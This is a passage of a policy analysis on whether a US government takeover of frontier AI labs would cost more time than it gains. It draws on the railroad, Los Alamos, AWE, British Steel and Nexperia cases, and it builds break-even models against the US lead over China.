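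Most of the railroads' roughly 1.8 million employees stayed. McAdoo at first left the companies' presidents in place, then replaced them in May 1918 with federal managers, most of them from the same companies' senior staff. He also gave the workers a pay rise backdated to January, partly because war factories had been hiring them away.

Congress didn't decide what to pay the railroads' owners until March 1918, almost three months after the seizure. Each railroad received a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, or roughly $900 million a year for the whole industry. With this formula, nobody had to value hundreds of companies, but arguments over maintenance and other claims continued for years after the government returned the lines.

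Rail congestion at first got worse after the government took over. January 1918 was exceptionally cold, coal ran short, and the government ordered most factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days. Freight began to move normally in the spring, and the railroads carried about 3 percent more in 1918 than in 1917.

The disruption therefore lasted three to five months at most, and the takeover probably shortened it. Officials could send freight by the quickest route and share locomotives among companies, which competition and antitrust law had made difficult. Supporters of a government takeover of AI labs hope for a similar gain from pooling chips.

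The government lost about $1.1 billion over the 26 months it ran the railroads, more than it had spent in an ordinary year before the war. Running costs grew from about 70 cents of every dollar the railroads earned in 1917 to more than 80 cents in 1918, because wages and coal prices rose faster than freight charges.

Taking over an AI lab would be harder than taking over the railroads was. A train driver who disliked working for the government had almost no other railroad to join, and moving freight depends much less on new ideas than research does.

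### Los Alamos, 1945 to 1948

The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, lost most of its staff while Congress was debating who should control atomic research. The government didn't take the laboratory from a private owner, since the Army had set it up in 1943 and the University of California ran it under contract. But after Japan surrendered in August 1945, its scientists didn't know which part of the government they would work for or whether the laboratory would survive.

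A bill introduced in October 1945 would have given military officers a large role in controlling atomic energy, and many scientists campaigned against it. President Truman signed a different law on August 1, 1946. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the Manhattan Project on January 1, 1947, more than 16 months after the fighting ended.

By then the staff had fallen from more than 3,000 to about 1,000. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, left in October 1945. His successor, Norris Bradbury, agreed to serve for six months and stayed for 25 years.

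Weapons work slowed but didn't stop. The laboratory supplied bombs of the wartime design for two tests in the Pacific in July 1946. It didn't test improved designs until April and May 1948, although its scientists had discussed the main ideas in 1945. According to declassified figures, the United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948.

The argument over control explains only part of this two-and-a-half-year delay. Many of the scientists had always meant to return to their universities after the war, and the work had become less urgent. Plutonium was also scarce because the Army shut down one of its three production reactors in 1946 to preserve the reactor. A takeover of an AI lab in the middle of a race would probably drive away a smaller share of the staff.

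However, the United States had time for a long delay in 1946, because the Soviet Union didn't test its first bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans. If the lead had been seven months, as jhallard estimated for AI in early 2026, the United States would have lost it, because the delay was several times as long.

### The Atomic Weapons Establishment, 2020 to 2021

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. The Ministry of Defence owned its sites, but the company that ran them belonged to Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. In November 2020 the ministry announced that it would take over the company, and it did so eight months later, on July 1, 2021. Only the company's ownership changed, so its roughly 6,000 employees kept the same employer and mostly the same managers.

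There is no public sign that the takeover interrupted the work, but warhead production is secret, so a delay of a few weeks might never have become public. It is hard to judge the effect from construction projects, because a warhead assembly building was already years late and more than £1 billion over budget before the ministry announced the takeover.

The ministry didn't announce a purchase price. It ended a contract due to run until 2025, and the three owners mainly lost the fees they would have earned until then.

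AWE is the only one of the five cases in which a government took over a working research laboratory from private owners, but the takeover changed little for its staff. They already had security clearances, worked almost entirely for the government and held no valuable shares. AWE is therefore reasonable evidence about the last step of a gradual takeover, in which a lab has already moved its best work into secure facilities, but it probably makes a sudden takeover look much easier than it would be.

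### British Steel, from April 2025

British Steel runs the United Kingdom's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe. The Chinese steelmaker Jingye bought the company in March 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In March 2025 Jingye turned down £500 million of public money towards new electric furnaces, said it was losing £700,000 a day and announced plans to close the blast furnaces. Officials soon learned that raw material orders were being cancelled or diverted. If a blast furnace runs out of raw materials and cools, restarting it is difficult and expensive.

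The government had no law it could use. David Bickerton, the official responsible for the steel programme, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the government had considered doing nothing, paying for the raw materials, buying the company by agreement, nationalizing it, and using existing emergency legislation, which turned out not to apply. Jingye wouldn't accept the government's conditions for paying for the raw materials.

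Parliament met on Saturday, April 12, and that day passed a law that let the business secretary give British Steel instructions but left Jingye as the owner. Officials and their advisers reached the site that evening, and Jingye's representatives lost access to the plant and the company's accounts. Two days later British Steel appointed an interim chief executive.

The British government narrowly prevented a permanent shutdown at British Steel's Scunthorpe site. By April 25 the stock of iron ore pellets was one day away from the minimum, and the next ship didn't arrive until April 30, according to *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

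The staff mostly welcomed the government. The permanent workforce grew by a tenth, from 3,683 on the day of the takeover to 4,052 at the end of January 2026, and some people who had left came back. A union official told MPs that the intervention had "settled the workforce down". Bickerton also said the company's managers had supported the government extremely well.

Even so, production fell short of the weekly plan almost every week up to the end of January 2026. The National Audit Office attributes this partly to old equipment and poor maintenance, which led to unplanned furnace outages. The government inherited those problems, so the shortfall is weak evidence that state control slows production.

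By the same date the government had spent £377 million on the intervention, including £15 million on advisers. Its funding for the company averaged £1.2 million a day, well above the daily loss Jingye had reported, but the government was also rebuilding stocks, raising pay and making the site safer.

Deciding who should own British Steel took much longer than taking control of it. Officials had planned for ministers to decide by the end of July 2025. When MPs asked why the emergency law hadn't included nationalization, officials said they had known too little about the company's condition and hadn't wanted to alarm foreign investors. They kept negotiating with Jingye, and the government nationalized British Steel on July 16, 2026, 15 months after it took control.

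A minister told Parliament that day that an independent valuer would decide what Jingye was owed, "and that could be nil" (Hansard, *British Steel*, 2026). Jingye demands compensation for all its losses and has started consultations under an investment treaty, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026).

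British Steel's cost to the government keeps rising. The government had provided £555 million by June 18, 2026, and in September it still had no credible plan for making the company financially sustainable, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026).

British Steel's workers were about to lose their jobs when the government stepped in, so they had good reason to stay. Researchers at a thriving lab would have much more to lose from a takeover, so in that respect a lab takeover would be harder than this case suggests. The case also makes a lab takeover look too expensive, because British Steel had old furnaces and heavy losses.

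### Nexperia, from September 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese electronics company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, the law's first use since 1952, according to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025). The government alleged that Nexperia's chief executive had tried to move technology and other assets to a foreign company.

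The Dutch order let the economics minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. Regular production could continue, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) explains that an appeal wouldn't have suspended the order. In a separate case brought by Nexperia's other directors, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put the company's shares under independent management. The finance chief became interim chief executive, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*.

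China responded by restricting exports from all of Nexperia's sites in the country. Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe but sends them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. The plant had handled half of the company's global volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs*. The head of Nexperia's Chinese arm put the figure higher, at about 70 percent of shipments, in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

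The shortage affected carmakers within weeks. Volkswagen had to change its purchasing, and Honda paused production at a factory in Mexico, according to European Interest's *Dutch government suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*.

The worst of the shortage lasted about a month. China had eased the restrictions by November 7, as Shubhendu (2025) reported in *China lifts ban on Nexperia chip exports*, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19. Nexperia still has to tell the minister when it moves production resources or knowledge between its sites, according to *Government intervention*, an account of the case by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

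But the company remained split. The court's measures stayed in force, and the Dutch side stopped supplying the Chinese plant with wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. The Chinese arm looked for other suppliers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, gives the Chinese arm's claim that it was mass-producing chips on larger wafers less than 11 months after losing its supply.

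By November 2026, Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries had in effect split from the rest of the group and were under Wingtech's control, according to the court-appointed officials quoted in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia got no useful answer when it asked for the subsidiaries' financial data, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Nexperia is expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers to replace the lost capacity.

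Nexperia and Wingtech are now suing each other. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain in China*). Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets.

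On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million for disobeying, but that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials haven't decided whether to reduce Wingtech's stake.

The Dutch government may still have kept some technology in Europe that would otherwise have left. The United States had put Wingtech on an export blacklist in December 2024, and at about the time the Dutch government acted, it extended the restrictions to companies Wingtech controlled, including Nexperia. Some of the disruption might therefore have happened without the Dutch order.

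### The five cases side by side

| Takeover | What the government took | Who stayed | Effect on output | Time to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917–20 | Control of nearly all major railroads | Most staff and most senior managers below the presidents | Worse jams in January 1918, then slightly more freight than in 1917 | Three to five months at most | About $1.1 billion in federal losses |
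| Los Alamos, 1945–48 | Nothing from private owners; control passed from the Army to a civilian agency | About a third of the staff | Few bombs, and no test of an improved design until 1948 | About two and a half years | No separate figure |
| AWE, 2020–21 | The company that ran the sites | Nearly everyone | No interruption that the public knows of | None known | No purchase price announced |
| British Steel, from 2025 | Power to give instructions, then ownership 15 months later | The workforce and British managers, but not the owner's representatives | Both furnaces stayed in use despite unplanned outages, but production was below plan almost every week | No permanent shutdown; still unprofitable | £555 million in funding by June 2026, plus advisers and any compensation |
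| Nexperia, from 2025 | Power to block decisions; a court removed the chief executive | Most managers in Europe, while the Chinese arm broke away | Severe chip shortage for about a month, then a split supply chain | Not complete after 14 months | No total; both sides claim damages |

The lightest legal intervention, at Nexperia, caused the worst interruption of supplies. AWE changed owners completely without any visible interruption.

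### What separated short disruptions from long ones

Keeping staff seems to have mattered most. Work continued at the railroads, AWE and British Steel, where most people stayed, while Los Alamos lost about two-thirds of its staff and needed years to recover. Railroad workers and steelworkers also got pay rises, which supports the case for retention pay at a lab.

Replacing senior leaders did little harm. McAdoo removed the railroad presidents, and British Steel had a new chief executive within two days. In both cases, the managers below the top level knew how to run the business. Replacing a lab's leaders might do more harm, because researchers can be very loyal to particular leaders, as OpenAI's staff were to Sam Altman in 2023.

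Having a law ready in advance helped less than one might expect. The Dutch government's existing law couldn't stop China from retaliating, while Britain had to write a new law but Parliament passed it in a day. Legal uncertainty was damaging at Los Alamos, where for a year and a half nobody could tell the scientists who would be in charge. It did less damage at British Steel, where ownership remained unsettled for almost as long, because the workers knew who was running the plant and paying their wages.

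An American president couldn't count on Congress to pass a law in one day. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, but a president can face a Congress controlled by the other party, as will happen from January 2027, when the Democrats will control both houses. A president who acted without Congress might have to give the lab back, as Truman did with the steel mills after 55 days.

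Retaliation does the most damage when a company depends on something the government can't control or quickly replace. Jingye could cut off British Steel's raw materials, but the British government could buy more from other suppliers. The Dutch government couldn't replace the Dongguan plant in a few weeks or give orders to its managers.

Most American labs are in a better position than Nexperia. They have no foreign parent company, and their cloud providers are American, so the government could pressure those providers or issue them priority orders. The labs rely on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture most of their advanced chips, but they could keep using the chips they already have if new deliveries were delayed.

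Google DeepMind is the closest match to Nexperia, because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. If the US government seized it without Britain's agreement, the British government could try to keep the London research under British control, and the US government might then own the company without being able to direct its staff.

Five cases can't prove which of these conditions mattered most. The two with the longest disruptions also differ in almost every other way, including the type of work, the country and whether there was a private owner.

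### How well the comparison fits an AI lab

The five cases cannot give an average or a probability, because they are few and each was chosen to illustrate a particular cost. Most attracted attention because something had gone badly wrong. Uneventful transfers such as AWE's are easier to overlook, so this selection probably overstates how much a typical takeover disrupts the work.

An interruption would harm an AI lab more than an equally long one harmed the five organizations, because none of them made a product that loses most of its value within months. When exports resumed, carmakers still wanted the same Nexperia chips, and a steel rail delivered in June is as useful as one delivered in May. An AI model released six months late may already be worse than its rivals.

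A takeover of AI labs might also cause more people to leave than these earlier takeovers did. Steelworkers in Scunthorpe had few similar jobs nearby, and most scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment would have had trouble finding another employer in Britain that designs warheads. AI researchers have more choices, though they would have fewer if the government took over all the leading labs at once.

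The length of the disruption also depends on the purpose of the takeover. The British government wanted AWE and British Steel to carry on with much the same work. A government that took over AI labs to speed up their research would want to merge teams, pool chips and perhaps move people to secure sites, all of which would interrupt that research. Only the railroads went through a reorganization on that scale, and sharing locomotives is simpler than combining two research programmes. This is another reason to expect longer disruption at the labs.

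Some differences suggest that taking over an AI lab would be less disruptive. A stopped training run can resume from a checkpoint, whereas British Steel was days from possible damage to its furnaces. Los Alamos had to replace each scientist who left with another scientist, but AI agents do a growing share of a lab's research and wouldn't resign. A lab that kept its chips and the people who direct its agents would probably face a shorter delay than the physical interruptions at Nexperia or the slow recovery at Los Alamos.

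## Would the one-time costs cancel the gain in speed?

A government project might need about two and a half years to make up the time lost in a seizure that staff opposed, or less than a year after a purchase that kept the staff and managers. Both estimates assume that the project would work a quarter faster than the private labs after the transition. Nobody has shown that it would, and if it were no faster, it would never make up the lost time.

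### How much faster could a government project work?

The best-known case for a government project is "IV. The Project", from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar cluster at record speed. He thought the labs might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies, rather than being literally nationalized.

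Aschenbrenner argues mainly that private companies can't protect the technology from spies and shouldn't control it on their own. He doesn't estimate how much time a merger would save.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much compute a government project could put into a training run. They imagined a project that spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of the American economy as the Apollo programme at its peak. Three years of that spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Extrapolating Nvidia's American sales gave a similar answer, about 3 × 10²⁹. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was possible by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

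Such a run would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have taken around five years to build. But developers had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and Berg and Ho think the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. They also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby plants, though the Act no longer allows requisitions.

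Pooling compute would help even if the government added no money. Berg and Ho estimate that a merged project would have four to five times as much compute as the largest single lab. Since training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, that would put the project about one year ahead. This one-year lead is a better measure of what a takeover would add than the two-year figure, because the government could also offer money and priority access to electricity to labs that stayed private.

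These estimates imply that progress would be roughly 17 to 40 percent faster. If the extra year of compute arrived over three years, compute would grow a third faster. Better algorithms also drive progress, so if compute accounted for half of it, overall progress would be about 17 percent faster. By the same method, the two-year estimate, spread over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, gives 40 percent. Compute's half share is a guess, but a gain of 25 percent is a reasonable middle value before allowing for bad management.

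The estimate of what public money could add is also out of date. In 2025, Apollo-scale public funding of $244 billion a year would have been far more than any lab could spend. Anthropic's commitments alone now average almost half that from late 2027 to 2030, so public funding on that scale would make less difference.

Sharing methods might also add some speed, since each lab keeps its best techniques secret and rivals probably repeat one another's failed experiments. But jhallard warns that a technique designed for one lab's model architecture may be hard to use in another's. Chips are easier to share, and officials could reassign an existing data centre within weeks if the new users could make it work.

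### Why it might not be faster

More chips can't shorten every step. Before a very large training run, researchers do a series of smaller ones to find problems, and each has to finish before they can learn from it. Berg and Ho think this may be partly why training GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They also note that a war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons for starting a national project, could cut off the supply of chips.

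In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that merging the labs would increase the American lead. They accept that pooled compute would speed up the work, but expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. China might respond by merging its own labs, possibly more efficiently. It might also blockade Taiwan or try harder to steal the models. Hadshar and Davidson can't say which effects would be larger, but their best guess is that merging wouldn't make the US much more likely to develop artificial general intelligence first.

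Competition is probably the private system's main advantage. jhallard says the leading labs overtake one another within weeks, and expects a state-backed champion without serious rivals to slow down. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. A merger would leave the US with one. If that project chose the wrong research direction, no other American lab's results would reveal the mistake.

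Competition also wastes chips on duplicate work, and nobody has measured whether this slows progress more than competitive pressure speeds it up. A government could keep some of that pressure by running several teams inside one project, though the teams would face little threat of losing customers to one another.

The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the question either. It sped up work on the atomic bomb because few people were pursuing one before the government paid for it, whereas the AI labs already have plenty of money and a strong reason to hurry. Officials were also slow to start. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research money and received only $6,000, and that his colleague Leo Szilard blamed the authorities for a delay of at least a year.

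### The break-even time

The break-even time is how long after a takeover the project catches up with where the private lab would have been. Suppose work stops completely for *d* months, then continues at 1 + *g* times its old speed. After *t* months, the private lab would have made *t* months of progress. The project has made (1 + *g*)(*t* – *d*). The two are equal when

$$t = \frac{d(1+g)}{g}$$

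If a takeover stops work for three months and then makes it 25 percent faster, *t* is 3 × 1.25 ÷ 0.25, or 15 months. The project falls three months behind during the stoppage, then needs twelve months of faster work to reach the point it would have reached without the takeover.

| Gain in speed (*g*) | One-month stall | Three-month stall | Six-month stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 months | 33 months | 66 months |
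| 25% | 5 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 100% | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Zero or less | Never | Never | Never |

A small error in estimating the gain can shift the break-even date more than a large error in estimating the stall. If the gain is 10 percent instead of an expected 25 percent, breaking even takes more than twice as long. The gain may also start late, because merging teams takes time. Each month of normal speed between the end of the stall and the start of the gain delays the break-even by a month.

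Most of the losses from a takeover would reduce a lab's output without stopping it entirely. If output falls by a share *a* and the loss then fades with a time constant of *τ* months (about 37 percent of it remains after *τ* months), the total loss is about *aτ* months of normal output. A 20 percent loss with a time constant of 12 months is therefore equivalent to stopping for 2.4 months.

This conversion is less accurate when the gain starts early. If the project became 25 percent faster on the first day and lost 20 percent of its output, the two effects would cancel at the start, and the project would never fall behind.

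### How long is the American lead?

Western experts generally put the lead at around six months, according to the most recent broad estimate, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, New York Times, September 2026).

Other estimates put Chinese models three to eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, and suggests that the gap may be widening. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

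The lead has also varied over time. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

Differences between tests explain some of the disagreement. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But in July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 percent on a British and American government test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack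 ability, study shows* (2026). Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). A government that mainly cared about cyberwarfare might therefore have more time than the six-month estimate suggests.

If American labs were six months ahead of Chinese labs, a complete three-month stop at all the American labs would halve their lead, and a stop of more than six months would let the Chinese labs overtake them. Most of the interruptions to training considered earlier would last days or weeks.

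A takeover might also speed China up. Some departing researchers could join Chinese labs, and the Chinese government could start a crash programme in response. If the rival's speed rises by a share *r*, the time needed to restore the original lead becomes

$$t = \frac{d(1+g)}{g-r}$$

If conversion stalls the project for three months and then speeds it up by 25 percent, restoring the lead takes 15 months from the start of the stall, provided the rival's pace doesn't change. It takes about 19 months if the rival speeds up by 5 percent, and more than three years if it speeds up by 15 percent. If the rival's speedup (*r*) is as large as the project's (*g*), the project never restores the lead.

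But an American stall might slow China down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's gap matters less than how it would change if American labs slowed. They distinguish what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the US, for example through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

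It is uncertain how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from American labs' work. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't think this fully explains how Chinese labs are catching up.

Suppose copying American labs accounted for 30 percent of Chinese progress. During a three-month American stop, China would then advance at 70 percent of its usual speed and cut the American lead by 2.1 months instead of three. But China would also copy 30 percent of any later American speed gain, so restoring the lead would still take 15 months. China's slowdown might also come too late to help, because Chinese labs could keep learning from models that American labs had already released.

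### Three kinds of takeover

The table compares a seizure that staff oppose, a purchase that keeps the staff and managers, and priority orders that leave the owners in place. The first two cover all the leading labs, because otherwise the government couldn't pool their compute. The loss figures are all assumptions, based where possible on the evidence on departures and interruptions.

| | Seizure opposed by staff | Purchase with staff and managers kept | Priority orders |
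|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | None |
| First loss of output | 24% | 8% | 5% |
| Time constant of recovery | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Equivalent stall | 5.8 months | 1.5 months | 0.3 months |
| Later gain in speed | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Break-even time | 29 months | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| Position after three years, compared with no takeover | 2 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 1.5 months ahead |

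In the seizure, officials stop training for about six weeks to improve security. Half the researchers leave, as in the harsh version of the earlier example, and the rest work a tenth less. Recovery takes 18 months because the government pays less and can't easily hire foreigners, though this is still much faster than the recovery at Los Alamos after the war.

In the purchase scenario, 22 percent of the researchers leave, in line with Kim's study of acquired start-ups, and training pauses for two weeks. The Atomic Weapons Establishment showed less disruption, but it was an easier case.

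Under priority orders, government work at first takes 5 percent of each lab's staff and compute. The labs stay separate, so they don't pool anything. They gain only a little speed, from getting chips and power equipment sooner.

Priority orders break even first because they delay the work so little, but after three years the purchase leaves the project much further ahead. The seizure takes more than two years to break even, and after three it is only slightly further ahead than priority orders. If the gain in speed were 10 percent instead of 25, the purchase would take 16.5 months to break even and the seizure more than five years.

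These results depend on when the gain arrives. In a month-by-month calculation, the purchase breaks even after about four months if the gain starts on the first day, and ten if it takes six months to arrive. The seizure breaks even after 22 and 27 months in the same two cases, and after 34 if the gain takes a year.

If the gain in speed from the seizure took a year to arrive, the labs would lose about 3.4 months of progress before they started to recover, leaving 2.6 months of a six-month lead. If the gain never came, they would eventually lose almost all of the lead. With the purchase, they would lose a month and a half at most.

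A government also has to keep the labs long enough to benefit. If it seized them in December 2026, it would make up the time lost in the transition around May 2029, a few months after the next president took office. A president who acted without Congress could lose the labs in court much sooner and never recover that time.

Break-even may also come too late to matter. If the labs fully automate their research in 2027 or 2028, as they expect, and that decides the race, a takeover's effect over the next year or two matters most. Under the table's assumptions, the seizure would still be behind after two years, while the purchase would be ahead by about four months.

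For the same reason, Aschenbrenner thinks that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early. He would want a couple of years to improve security, prepare officials and get a merged lab working. Waiting could make departures less damaging, because automation could leave the labs relying on fewer people. But if waiting two years cut the stall from six months to two, a project with a 25 percent gain in speed would still need ten months after the takeover to catch up. It would catch up 34 months from now, compared with 30 if the government acted at once, even with the longer stall.

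### What if progress is accelerating?

The break-even formula treats a month of normal progress as the same amount now and two years from now. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of METR's data, suggests this may be wrong. The length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

After a three-month stall, the tasks models could do would be about 24 percent shorter than without the stall at the older rate, and about 44 percent shorter at the newer rate. The analysis predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, because part of the growth came from a rapid increase in the share of compute spent on one training method.

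The effect of acceleration on the break-even time depends on what causes the acceleration. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year because of outside improvements available to every lab, such as better chips. A project that stalled for three months and then ran 25 percent faster would break even after about 11.5 months, instead of 15 at a constant pace, because the stall would come while progress was still slow and the 25 percent gain would apply to the faster months that followed.

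If a lab accelerates because its own models help build better ones, a stall delays that process too. The project then goes through the same stages as the private lab, starting three months late and moving a quarter faster, so it still breaks even at 15 months. But the gap in ability between the two could be much larger before then.

It is not clear how close the second kind of acceleration is. In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) that the labs' published figures were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He was more struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was doubling every month, but he thought the growth could partly reflect how the spending was measured.

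### What if the costs last and the gains don't?

Some departures might permanently reduce a lab's output, as the deaths of eminent scientists permanently reduced the output of their co-authors. Even after the transition, a government project might also keep hiring less capable people than a private lab would.

If a project would otherwise be 25 percent faster but permanently loses 8 percent of its output, its real gain is 15 percent. It would take 23 months to recover from a three-month stall, instead of 15. A permanent loss of 20 percent would cancel the gain. On the table's assumptions, a project that began with a seizure and never replaced the researchers it drove out would therefore never catch up.

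The gain might be temporary as well. A merger can pool the labs' existing chips only once, and Berg and Ho estimate that this is worth about one year of growth in compute, or six months of progress if compute accounts for half of progress. If the project then grew no faster than the private labs would have, it would come out ahead only if the stall lasted less than six months. The seizure's 5.8-month stall would cancel nearly all of the gain.

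A larger pool of chips could also keep research faster for years by letting researchers run more experiments. Whether the speedup lasted would depend on how quickly good ideas ran out. This is one reason the formula's assumption of a constant gain is the most doubtful part of the calculation.

The private labs might also slow down without a takeover, which would strengthen the case for one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that growth in compute, investment and power can continue until 2030, but says investors could lose confidence, governments could impose tight rules, or chips and energy could run short. If the labs were about to lose a fifth of their speed, a government project that kept the old pace would be 25 percent faster than the labs. In the collapse that Schneier and Sanders describe, it could be several times faster.

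### One lab or all of them?

If the government took over only one lab, the others would keep working, so the US would probably keep most of its lead even if the takeover went badly. But the government's lab could fall behind, and it would gain little from pooling compute unless officials took chips from the remaining private labs, which would slow those labs down.

Taking over all the labs at once would allow the full gain in speed, and fewer people would leave, but it would risk the whole US lead over China. jhallard finds it ironic that the government puts so much effort into denying China chips to protect a lead of only months, and might then disrupt the labs that created that lead.

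The government could instead take the labs over one at a time, which would leave several of them working normally throughout. It could also learn from the first takeover and stop if too many researchers left. But staff and investors at the other labs would know what was coming, and some would leave early. The benefits of pooling would also arrive much later, after the last lab had joined.

### Aims other than speed

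A slower project could still be worthwhile if it kept the models from being stolen. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that argues for deeper government involvement, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify a government project, since only the government could vet staff thoroughly and protect the data centres against attack.

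Theft would directly reduce the lead, because a thief gets a finished model without repeating the research. Suppose private labs are six months ahead but face a 50 percent chance of a theft that eliminates the whole lead. On average they would keep three months. If a takeover shortened the lead by two months but cut the chance of theft to 20 percent, the average would be 3.2 months, so the two options would be almost equally good. Both probabilities are invented.

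Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, and attackers might try sooner, before its defences were ready. They see no reason why the government couldn't protect several private labs instead. That would avoid most of the delay from converting the labs, though staff might resent being vetted whether they worked for the government or a private lab.

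Control is another aim. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will be too powerful for any chief executive to command, and that elected governments have centuries of practice in restraining military power. Hadshar and Davidson worry more about the government. A single project would have no American rivals with the skill to expose its abuses, and they think it would make a coup easier. This is mainly why their best guess is that merging the labs would do more harm than good, though they say they are very uncertain.

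Some people would welcome a slower pace for the sake of safety. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a country with a longer lead has more room to pause and test its models before making them more powerful. For safety, then, a stall is harmful only to the extent that it lets China catch up. If Chinese labs depended heavily on copying American models, or if the two governments had agreed to slow down together, even a long stall would shrink the lead only a little.
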